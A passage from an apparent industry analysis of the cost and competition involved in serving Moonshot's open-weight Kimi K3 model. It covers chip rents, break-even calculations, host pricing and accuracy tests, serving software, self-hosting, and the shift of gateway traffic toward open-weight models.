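The number of chips drops out of the formula, but it determines how much the host must spend before it has any customers. At an assumed $4 per accelerator-hour, 64 accelerators cost $6,144 a day. If customers buy ten million output tokens a day, each million costs the host about $614, while Moonshot charges $15. At that price, the host would need to sell about 410 million output tokens a day to break even on output alone.

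Four dollars an hour is a cautious estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* prices a GB200, the chip in an earlier 72-chip rack, from $1.86 an hour for the largest cloud companies to $2.60 at retail. At $2.60, the break-even point falls to about 266 million output tokens a day.

Leaving out the income from input changes the answer much more. The next table holds the $4 rent and Moonshot's list prices fixed and varies only what customers ask for.

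| Work | Income per million output tokens | Output tokens a day to break even | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $15 | 410 million | – |
| Contracts (10,000 tokens in, 2,000 out) | $30 | 205 million | 102,000 |
| Coding steps (142,000 in, 96% from the cache, 444 out) | $145 | 42 million | 95,000 |

To break even on output alone, Umans would need each of its 64 chips to produce 74 tokens a second without a pause, or 410 million a day in total. It measured 69 to 73 a second per B300 in the tests just described, so it would roughly break even if its machines were never idle. But those tests also included about eight tokens of fresh input for each token of output. If Umans also charged list price for that input, it would cover the chips' rent at about 40% utilisation.

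These sums leave out staff, failed machines and spare capacity for busy hours.

### DeepSeek's accounts for one day in 2025

Few developers publish figures on how they serve their models. On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published them for the system that ran its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours at the end of February, the system used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. It processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from its cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

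DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. If every token had sold at R1's list price, revenue would have been $562,027, which is 545% more than the cost and gives a profit margin of about 85%.

The company said its real income was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training, research and staff. So it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's profits, but good evidence about the cost of serving at large scale. Even if all the costs it includes are assigned to output tokens, a million of them cost about 52 cents.

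DeepSeek kept costs low partly by serving each user slowly, at about 20 tokens a second, which allowed very large batches. It spread the model's experts over 144 chips for generating output, and it returned servers to research at night when traffic fell. An independent host that does no research can't reuse idle servers this way, though it could try to sell the spare capacity at a discount.

Outsiders quickly learned to run DeepSeek's design. On 5 May, nine weeks after the disclosure, the SGLang team published a guide to serving DeepSeek's models on 96 H100s, according to the news page of Mooncake, an open-source project that grew out of Moonshot's serving system. In July 2025, Mooncake's software was running Kimi K2 on 128 H200s and generating 288,000 tokens a second.

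### Benchmarks of Kimi K3 in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, replayed the AgentX coding sessions on GB200s in August 2026. Its cost estimates assume the lowest rent, $1.86 an hour, and are per million total tokens. Most of those tokens are cached input, so the estimates look much lower than the $15 Moonshot charges per million output tokens.

| Speed for each user (tokens a second) | Total tokens a second per chip | Cost per million total tokens |
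|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,234 | $0.083 |
| 50 | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| 75 | 3,152 | $0.16 |
| 100 | 2,273 | $0.23 |
| 150 | 1,247 | $0.41 |

At Moonshot's list prices, the median coding request brings in about 45 cents per million total tokens. Serving it at 50 tokens a second would cost a host 11 cents per million at the lowest rent and 16 cents at the retail rate. Both leave a wide margin if the machines are full. At 150 tokens a second, the cost nearly equals the price, so a host using this hardware could hardly sell K3 at that speed and list price and still make a profit.

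These results need some caution, because SemiAnalysis also lists a fastest time to the first token of 0.8 milliseconds, which is implausible for prompts of this length, and the sessions arrive more evenly than real customers do. Its numbers also differ widely between comparisons. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 serves K3 at 212 tokens a second per user for about 8 cents per million tokens, less than half the cost in the firm's other comparison, which is for a slower speed. Software changes between the runs probably explain much of the gap.

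In the same comparison, the GB300 processes 11,814 tokens a second, while the H200, an older Nvidia chip, processes 70. This 169-fold gap is a poor measure of the chips themselves. The H200's figure is the same at every speed, which suggests that SemiAnalysis had only one working setup to measure. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that the older chips need specially tuned programs for K3 and that nobody has written them. A user who got the model running on sixteen H200s reports in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that one of the two main serving programs failed with a memory bug while loading the weights.

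### How much of the difficulty is skill?

Tuning matters on new chips too. When LMSYS first ran K3 for a single user, the model generated 44 tokens a second. Fifteen rounds of tuning raised that to 112.5 on the same hardware. The biggest gains came from speeding up communication between chips, where any time saved shortens the wait for the next token by the same amount.

More important for an outside host, LMSYS gave the result away. So did the vLLM developers, who independently reached 118 tokens a second. Nvidia wrote some of the programs that both teams used. SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X, a chip from Nvidia's main rival AMD, gave better value than the GB300 on part of the range. But AMD achieved this with its own serving program, so hosts that use the standard vLLM software don't yet get the full benefit.

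Choosing the right setup takes skill that doesn't come with the model's weights. Umans tried five arrangements of K3 in a week. Its first, on sixteen B200s, could safely run only two coding sessions at a time. Another arrangement of the same sixteen chips could hold about 150 conversations of 150,000 tokens each in memory, but generated at most about 430 tokens a second in total. The company settled on B300s, which produced three times as much per chip as B200s for about 1.4 times the rent.

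Drafting speeds up K3 without changing its answers. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass and keeps those it would have generated itself. vLLM's developers used drafting to raise K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, and LMSYS reached 423.

When Umans tried drafting with eight sessions at once, its total output fell by 27%. Each pass checked eight positions but kept only about 1.2 tokens, and on busy chips the wasted checking displaced other customers' work. LMSYS has a version that skips guesses unlikely to succeed. With 256 requests at once, it produced 68% more output on chat than checking every guess did, but Umans could not yet use it with its chosen setup. A host that relied on single-user results might have turned drafting on and made its service more expensive to run.

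Moonshot has surely learned things about serving K3 that it has not published, since it had the model first and handles more of this traffic than a newcomer does. But Umans used public software to get a service working on release day, without a partnership or advance notice, and made it generally available on 1 August, five days later. These results are reported by Umans itself, which has an interest in looking capable. Even so, Moonshot's lead in skill offers it limited protection, since a small company can narrow it this far in a week.

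### Capital and steady demand

Most individuals can't afford to serve K3, but for a company the capital needed is only a modest barrier. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, on spot machines, which are cheaper because the owner can take them back. For regular service, Umans recommends groups of 32 B300s, half of a 64-chip system. At $4 an hour per chip, each group would cost about $1.1 million a year. Hosts already spend far more than that. Getting the newest chips may be harder than paying for them, and a host that only had H200s would struggle to sell K3 at a competitive price.

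Steady demand is harder to get than money or software. A host pays for its chips even when no one is using them. Coding agents make the problem worse because they send bursts of requests and then wait for their tools to finish. AMD, which worked with Moonshot on serving an earlier Kimi model, describes this traffic as bursty and dominated by the cache. The host has to keep idle conversations in memory or process them again when the agent sends its next request.

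A host also can't combine customers of different models in one batch, because each model has its own weights. Fifty models with a little traffic each are much more expensive to run than one model with the same total traffic. Moonshot can concentrate its customers on K3, while a host that offers many models spreads its customers across them. Gateways can also raise costs if they send successive steps of one conversation to different sellers, because the new seller doesn't have the earlier steps in its cache.

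Still, a host needs far less traffic than Moonshot has. Once it can fill one efficient group of machines, it serves more customers mostly by adding copies of that group, at the same cost per token. Umans, which says it funds itself, processes a trillion tokens a week across all its models. If about a tenth of that were coding work on K3 at Moonshot's list prices, the revenue would pay for 64 accelerators at $4 an hour each.

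## Can independent hosts match the developer's price and quality?

Umans got K3 running within a week of its release. K3's hosts in general seem able to match Moonshot's own service, which weakens the serving-cost argument. By late November 2026, nineteen companies were selling K3 through OpenRouter alone, some for less than half of Moonshot's price. Most of the hosts that outsiders have tested also give answers about as accurate as Moonshot's.

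### Who sells other companies' models

Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten and DeepInfra specialise in running models for other companies. The large clouds also sell access to open models, Amazon through Bedrock, Google through Vertex and Microsoft through Azure. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova design their own chips and sell access to models that run on them, usually competing on speed. Cerebras generated 1,652 tokens a second from the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in April 2026, compared with 615 for Fireworks, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

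OpenAI also uses Cerebras hardware, for a service tier that runs its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, compared with 65 on its ordinary service, according to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*. So even a rich developer sometimes needs an outside company to serve its closed model at top speed.

Gateways such as OpenRouter make it easy to switch between hosts. A customer requests K3 and chooses to favour price, speed or a balance of the two. OpenRouter then picks the host, and if that host returns an error, it sends the request to another one.

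This weakens one version of the serving-cost argument. Besanson and Celani argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) that companies able to serve frontier models reliably at scale may control a bottleneck that other businesses depend on. One of their conditions is that customers find it hard to switch. Switching may well be hard for a company that has built its product around Claude, but someone who buys K3 through OpenRouter can change hosts without noticing.

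### What K3 cost from July to November

On release day, most of the seven hosts charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Ten weeks later, on 5 October, ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 offers, with input prices starting at $0.65 and output prices at $9. By 25 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3 showed input prices starting at $0.15 and output prices at $9.50. It listed 28 offers, including faster versions that some hosts sell alongside the standard one. Fourteen had a lower input price than Moonshot's, ten matched its prices and four cost more.

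The law firm's contract, which costs six cents at Moonshot's prices, would have cost 2.2 cents from the host that charged $0.28 for input and $9.60 for output, and nine cents from the most expensive host. The 2.2-cent offer was also fast, at 111 tokens a second, and had no recorded downtime. It handled 14.4% of the K3 tokens that passed through OpenRouter, more than any other offer, so no single host dominated that traffic. Because the figure excludes customers who buy directly from Moonshot, it doesn't show how much of K3's total business the hosts have taken.

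List prices can be misleading because hosts differ in how much input they reuse from their caches. The ten offers at exactly $3 and $15 all charged $0.30 for cached input, but their customers paid averages ranging from $0.45 to $2.22 per million input tokens. A coding step of median length costs about seven cents at the lowest of these rates and about 32 cents at the highest. Some of the difference comes from what customers sent, since a host can only reuse text it has already processed. The most expensive of the ten handled only 0.2% of the tokens.

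Speed varied even more than price. The table shows part of a 25 October comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It comes from *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the Japanese version of the company's page tracking K3's sellers. Accuracy is each seller's score as a percentage of the score Artificial Analysis gets when it runs K3 itself.

| Seller | Accuracy | Output tokens a second | Cost per benchmark task |
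|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 38 | $2.00 |
| Together AI | 100% | 55 | $2.16 |
| Makora | 97% | 61 | $1.18 |
| Nebius | 100% | 111 | $1.81 |
| Databricks | 93% | 112 | $1.85 |
| Fireworks AI | 97% | 115 | $1.91 |
| Parasail | 102% | 201 | $4.14 |
| LithosAI (cheapest offer) | 98% | 250 | $1.69 |
| Inco (fast offer) | – | 540 | $3.77 |

Moonshot was the slowest of the seventeen offers. Nebius matched Moonshot's accuracy at nearly three times the speed and charged 10% less per task. LithosAI looked even better, but its offer may not have lasted. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eleven sellers, and LithosAI was not among them.

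Moonshot may be slow on purpose, because larger batches make each token cheaper to produce. It may also be short of chips. In the November tests, 8.8% of requests to Moonshot failed with an error, a timeout or a refusal because of too much traffic. Eight of the other ten sellers had no failures. If Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants K3, some of the hosts' sales are to customers it would have had to turn away, so Moonshot loses fewer sales to the hosts than they make.

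### Why did most hosts start at Moonshot's price?

Many hosts charge exactly the same prices for Kimi K3, $3 and $15, and similar costs can't explain this. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* finds that, at 50 tokens a second for each user, serving a million tokens costs 8 cents on Nvidia's GB300 and 26 cents on AMD's MI355X. Hosts with different chips are unlikely to have set the same prices independently.

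A licence fee is a better explanation, at least for the larger hosts. Willison notes that any company selling access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over twelve months. A fee under such an agreement would leave less room for discounts. Relace, Inference.net and Wafer had the cheapest input on 5 October, and they may be small enough not to need an agreement. Baseten and Databricks were still charging $3 and $15 on 8 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. But Together AI, one of the best-known hosts, was already charging about 10% less than Moonshot in October, so the licence doesn't seem to stop every large host from offering discounts.

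Two other explanations are scarce capacity and uncertainty at launch. A host whose machines are full gains nothing by cutting its price. On the first day, a host doesn't know how many customers it will get or what serving them will cost, so the developer's price is a safe place to start. Both explanations fit the price cuts that hosts made over the following months. The lowest input price had fallen by 78% by early October, before Moonshot announced a successor.

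That successor, K3.1 Pro, arrived on 23 October at $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Having a better model available for less made K3 less valuable to customers, which probably explains part of the later fall. Moonshot promised to release the new weights by 4 November. Until then, it could sell K3.1 Pro without competition, and on the first day it was the only seller listed in ModelIndex's *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

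Many hosts charge the developer's price even for older models. *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, from the small price-comparison site Token Monopoly, compared 22 sellers' prices in June 2026 for a customer that buys 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month. Moonshot charged $263. Eleven hosts charged less, seven charged the same and three charged more. The cheapest charged $204, 22% less than Moonshot. Some K3 hosts offered much larger discounts in November.

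### DeepSeek undercuts its own hosts

DeepSeek provides the strongest evidence that developers have an advantage in serving their own models. In July 2026, its V4 Pro model cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 and China's Open-Weight Model Wave*. CueCloud's founder found the same model at Fireworks and Baseten for four times as much, at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output. In August, Artificial Analysis found that V4 Pro's most expensive host charged 10.9 times as much as DeepSeek, the cheapest seller.

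The two hosts charged exactly four times DeepSeek's price for both input and output. A real difference in costs would be unlikely to produce the same whole-number ratio for both, so DeepSeek may have chosen to sell its model cheaply. If the prices did reflect costs, DeepSeek would have a lead in serving that hosts could not easily close.

The price gap between DeepSeek and the cheapest independent hosts had almost closed by early December. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers an updated version of the model, lists the cost of a benchmark task as $1.77 from DeepSeek, $1.85 from Nebius and $1.86 from Novita. Baseten charged $4.95 but finished the task in 13 minutes, compared with 19 for DeepSeek.

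Independent hosts can undercut Moonshot AI on K3 more easily than DeepSeek on V4 Pro because K3 is expensive. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, while the median for open models of similar size is $2.10. V4 Pro's licence requires no separate agreement from hosts, yet they have struggled to beat DeepSeek's price. The developer's own price seems to matter more than the licence in these cases. If a developer charges close to what serving costs, hosts have little room to take its customers, but the developer also makes little money from those customers.

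### Same weights, different answers

A host can save money in ways that make the model worse, such as storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or cutting off long answers. It can also make the model worse by mistake. Tool calls, the instructions a model writes to make a program do something such as open a file, are especially error-prone because the model has to write them in a fixed format and the host's software has to read them correctly.

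vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that tool calling was broken when an engineer ran the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM with its standard settings. The engineer was trying to match the result from Moonshot's own API, where a test of 4,000 requests produced 1,286 tool calls, all correctly formatted.

The early gaps affected other developers' models too. Durner, a software blogger, cites tests in which gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, scored 6.3 percentage points lower on a science benchmark through Amazon than through the leading host, though Amazon later improved. In August 2025, Willison remarked that even knowing how heavily a host had compressed a model wasn't enough to predict its performance.

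Customers often don't know how a host has quantized a model. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of the gateway Glama said it had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". This is one operator's claim, and the operator named no hosts and gave no measurements. Hosts could still be tempted to lie, because a customer who gets a slightly worse answer will probably blame the model.

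Artificial Analysis (2026) began testing hosts systematically in August. It runs its own copy of the developer's published weights with the recommended settings, and gives every host the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. It repeats each test several times and averages the results with equal weight. A score of 100% means the host did as well as Artificial Analysis's own copy.

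Some hosts did badly on the first models that Artificial Analysis tested. The copy of gpt-oss-120b that it ran itself got 37% of the tool-calling tasks right, while some hosts got only 22%. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the hosts that allowed the shortest answers scored at most half of what they should have on the academic questions, because they cut the model off while it was still reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the reference.

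K3's hosts have done much better, scoring 93% to 102% in October and 95% to 101% in November. The scores above 100% suggest that gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Hosts also have less reason to compress K3, because Moonshot had already stored most of the model's parameters in four bits.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the copy of K3 used for comparison runs on one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, using SGLang and the ordinary published weights. Moonshot's own API scored 100%, the same as this copy. Artificial Analysis, whose main business is testing models, therefore matched Moonshot's accuracy with free software, although it didn't also have to serve thousands of customers.

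Hosts can still serve an older and smaller model badly. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed fifteen hosts of gpt-oss-120b on 24 November, some of which are shown here.

| Host | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 100% | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 98% | 31.6% |
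| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 6.3 | 78% | 0.0% |
| Together AI | $0.35 | 16.6 | 81% | 7.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock | $0.35 | 11.2 | 104% | 3.4% |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 92% | 0.7% |

The two cheapest hosts were unreliable, so they saved money partly by giving customers worse service. But Crusoe, at 12 cents a task, was accurate and fairly fast, and had no failed requests. Ten of the fifteen hosts scored at least 97%.

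Google had the lowest accuracy, though it almost certainly has the skill to run a model with 120 billion parameters. Together AI scored 81% on this model and 101% on K3 in the same month. Poor quality seems to come more often from unchecked settings than from a lack of skill, and a host can fix those settings once someone publishes a test that exposes the problem.

Moonshot has tested how other companies' hosting of its Kimi models compares with its own. Its post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores for the models. The company traced many of these to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next word, so it made its API enforce the right ones. It then noticed a subtler problem, a large gap on one benchmark between its own API and another company's. Tests of more hosts showed that such gaps were common.

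Moonshot's Vendor Verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then tests how well the hosted model reads text in images, understands pictures, solves competition mathematics problems, calls tools and writes software. The mathematics test requires very long answers, which reveal compression and memory faults that short answers don't. A complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20s each. Moonshot also lets hosts try models before release and plans to rank the hosts publicly.

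Bad hosts give careful customers a reason to buy directly from Moonshot, but they also make its models look worse than they are. Moonshot has decided that the damage to its models' reputation is the bigger problem, so it helps hosts match its own service. In doing so, it gives up some of the protection it has according to the serving-cost argument.

### How free software spreads the skill

Most hosts don't have to write a serving system from scratch. vLLM and SGLang already manage memory, group requests into batches and divide a model among chips. When someone adds support for a new model, every host can use it.

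Serving software now supports new open models very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* includes benchmark runs that began on 29 July, two days after Moonshot published the weights, using software built on vLLM. For its accuracy tests, Artificial Analysis runs its own copies of six open models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and the Chinese developer Z.ai, using either vLLM or SGLang for each.

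This software sometimes needs fixes before it can run a model properly. To run Meta's Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to use a development version of SGLang and add a separate fix for tool calls. A host that installed only the standard version might have had a model that could chat but not use tools properly. Moonshot's engineers work with the vLLM and SGLang teams to correct such faults in the shared code, so that each host doesn't have to find them itself.

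Shared software narrows the gap between an average host and a good one, but some hosts are still much faster than others. Inco's fast K3 service generates 540 tokens a second, fourteen times as many as Moonshot's, and costs nearly twice as much per task. Hosts can sell such speed to customers who wouldn't choose them for their price.

### Can the hosts make money?

Most hosts are private companies that don't publish accounts, so outsiders have to estimate their profits from prices. CueCloud's founder found that Fireworks charged $7 an hour for an H100 reserved for one customer, including serving software and support. The chip alone rented for $2.99 at Runpod and $4.19 at Lambda. If Fireworks paid those rates, it would have 40% to 57% of the price left to cover engineers, other costs and any profit.

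A host can make a profit serving K3 at list price. If it rents GB200s at the retail rate and runs them at full capacity, it keeps about 64% of its income from a median coding request after paying for the chips. At half capacity, the cost per token doubles and the host keeps 29%.

At the discounted prices of OpenRouter's most popular K3 offer, the same request brings in about 17 cents per million tokens, compared with 45 at list price. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving K3 at 100 tokens a second on GB200s costs 23 cents per million tokens even at the lowest rents, and this offer was slightly faster. The host may have newer chips or better software, or it may be losing money to win customers, in which case its price can't last.

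Hosts with older chips can't compete to serve K3. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving it on H200s costs $4.85 per million tokens, more than ten times what the coding request brings in at list price. Better software might reduce that cost a great deal, but for now hosts need recent chips to sell K3. This part of the serving-cost argument fits the market best.

Investors have been willing to pay for chips. DeepInfra, which sells K3 input for $2.85 per million tokens, has announced a $107 million funding round. If the company spent all of it renting accelerators at $4 an hour each, it could rent about 3,000 for a year, far more than a new K3 service needs.

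### Running a model on one's own machines

Self-hosting rarely saves money for a company with modest needs. CueCloud's founder calculated the cost of running Llama 3.3 70B on two H100s, which rent for $6,034 a month. At full capacity, they could process 23.2 billion tokens a month, for which Together AI would charge about $24,000. If rent were the only expense, a company would save money by using more than a quarter of that capacity. But a backup, staff and other expenses bring the total to four times the rent, or about $24,000, so the company would break even only at full capacity.

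Larger companies do better because they can spread the extra costs over more hardware. Suppose a company runs ten such pairs, keeps one more in reserve, employs a full-time engineer and pays ten times as much for other expenses. It would spend about $102,000 a month, while Together would charge about $241,000 for the work ten pairs can do at full capacity. The company would break even by using 42% of that capacity, which is possible if many people use the service throughout the day.

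K3 needs at least eight B300s, which at $4 an hour each cost about $23,000 a month. Even without counting staff to look after the machines, the law firm would have to summarise more than 384,000 contracts a month to save money compared with Moonshot's API, and over a million compared with the cheapest host. The higher volume would require about 800 output tokens a second around the clock, while Umans got 552 from a single server of this kind. So with one server, the firm probably couldn't beat the cheapest host's price, however many contracts it had.

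Companies often self-host for reasons other than price, such as keeping documents on their own premises or making sure that no supplier can cut off their access.

People also run small models on ordinary computers, usually with llama.cpp or a program built on it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied 7,681 changes made to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. The founder of llama.cpp began by compressing Meta's first Llama models to four bits per weight, so that one with seven billion parameters (K3 has 400 times as many) would fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

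Even this free software now depends largely on companies. Individual volunteers contributed about 65% of the changes in the first months and about 30% by 2026. Chipmakers have a reason to help because people buy their hardware to run models at home. llama.cpp includes code to support chips from Apple, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm, which have little or no part in the market for cloud AI chips. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the site from which most users download their models. Lee and colleagues argue that running models locally lets more people use AI but gives hardware makers and Hugging Face more control over which models will run.

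## How much use and spending has moved to open-weight models?

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on two large gateways that publish their figures, but most of the money still goes to closed models. In August 2026, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending on the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. So closed developers' share of tokens has fallen much further than their share of revenue, at least among customers who can switch easily.

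### Vercel's figures, month by month

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), the first of a monthly series, covered April and drew on the traffic of more than 200,000 teams. The June and July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column is calculated from the shares.

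| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending | Average closed price per token, as a multiple of the open one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% | – |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% | 7.8 |

Until June, the growth came mostly from DeepSeek, whose models are so cheap that they barely affected spending. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. These models cost customers more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, and Z.ai and Moonshot accounted for over 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending. Moonshot's share quadrupled, but only to 2.3%.

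The open-weight share of tokens has kept rising. On 19 October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time. That is probably the September figure, since each edition of the index covers the previous month.

Figures for single days are much less reliable. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh on its best days in June, but eleventh over the last week of the month. K3's eighth place in July was also a single-day rank.

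Vercel's open-weight shares for June and July are too low because it counted only the tokens of four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). It left out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and apparently also K3 when an independent host such as Baseten runs it. Vercel also revises its figures for earlier months, and by September its figure for April was 13%.

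*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) points out that the spending figures are estimates. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, whatever the customer paid. A large company with a discount from Anthropic spends less than Vercel assumes, and so does anyone who buys K3 from a host at half Moonshot's price.

### What the price gap means

In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, while closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost, on average, about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model ((86/44) ÷ (14/56)).

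Most of the price gap is between strong models and cheap ones, so a customer can't assume that an equally good open model would cost an eighth as much as a closed one. There is a similar gap among the models of a single closed developer, OpenAI. Between 4 and 16 September, its two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of its tokens on the gateway and 71% of the spending on its models, according to Kitson. By the same calculation, they cost 6.6 times as much per token as the rest of OpenAI's models. K3, which is closer in quality to the premium closed models, costs about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

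Some closed developers also sell cheap models. In July, a token from OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the gateway's average, compared with a sixteenth for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the average. Vercel observes that a customer who wants to cut costs sharply therefore has to leave Anthropic, while a customer of OpenAI or Google can move to a smaller model from the same company.

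Token counts are also a poor measure of how much useful work a model does, because agents resend the whole conversation at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November but made 21% of the requests. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Agents' tokens cost $0.12 per million in the second week of November, compared with $0.41 for people's, partly because much of what agents send is already cached.

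OpenRouter attributes the rise of open-weight models on its service mainly to agents. If agents use these models more than people do, the models' share of tokens overstates their share of the work. Spending is a better measure than token share of how much business closed developers could lose.

### Who the gateways leave out

Open-weight models now also process most of the tokens on OpenRouter. Their share rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost roughly eight to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model, depending on the November week, which is about the same price gap as on Vercel.

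OpenRouter's customers spend about a quarter of their money on open-weight models, compared with 14% at Vercel in August. The difference is partly due to timing and partly due to who the customers are. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter as the choice of developers who want the cheapest useful model from a very large selection. Vercel attracts teams that already build their apps on its platform. Large companies often prefer a gateway inside their own network, such as Kong's, and neither set of figures includes that traffic.

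People who chose a gateway because it makes switching easy are likely to switch more than everyone else. Vercel's customers change models by editing one line of code. Of the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models within the month. A bank with a two-year contract for Claude can't do that, and gateway data misses its spending, which goes straight to Anthropic or to a cloud company. The data also omits subscriptions to consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Self-hosted open-weight models are left out as well, which understates open-weight use, but this omission is probably much smaller.

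Shares on one gateway can also change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the wider market. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 38% in April to 11% in July, but this is weak evidence of a similar fall in its overall AI business.

The best-known survey of businesses found much less use of open-weight models, but it came a year before GLM-5.2 and K3. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies in mid-2025. According to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, Anthropic had 32% of business use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, while Meta's Llama had 9% and DeepSeek 1%. Menlo Ventures (2025) concluded that businesses were concentrating their spending on a few closed models because Western open-weight developers had fallen behind.

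More recent evidence suggests that business use has grown from this low base. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June 2026, counting models from any host. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) took Vercel's figures as strong evidence that developers' long-standing interest in open models was turning into real use. But one in eight is still a small minority, and a customer counts even if it uses an open model only for a trivial job.

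The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that open models are still only a fraction of all AI use, though developers are increasingly willing to trust them with real traffic. Nobody publishes a figure for the whole market. The open-weight share of all spending is almost certainly below the 14% that Vercel measured on its gateway in August, because most of the spending outside that figure goes to closed developers.

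### How far behind are the best open models?

Customers pay high prices for closed models mainly because the best models are closed, but their lead is small. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much.

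Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmarks differently. On its index, the best open model was five points behind on the same day. The average gap is eight points, or about four months of progress.

Mozilla got a similar answer from the work of METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open one succeeds equally often at tasks of about 7 hours. The difference may not matter for a two-hour task.

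The gap between open and closed models tends to reopen just as it closes. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* recounts that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had spent the previous year making its models cheaper and faster instead of smarter, and GPT-4o was no longer the leading model. In September, OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first of a new type of model that reasons before it answers.

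GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway on September 3, 2026, at twice the price per token of OpenAI's previous best model. It accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models within two days, and for 7.7% of all spending on the gateway over its first twelve days. Many customers are evidently willing to pay double for a better model soon after it comes out.

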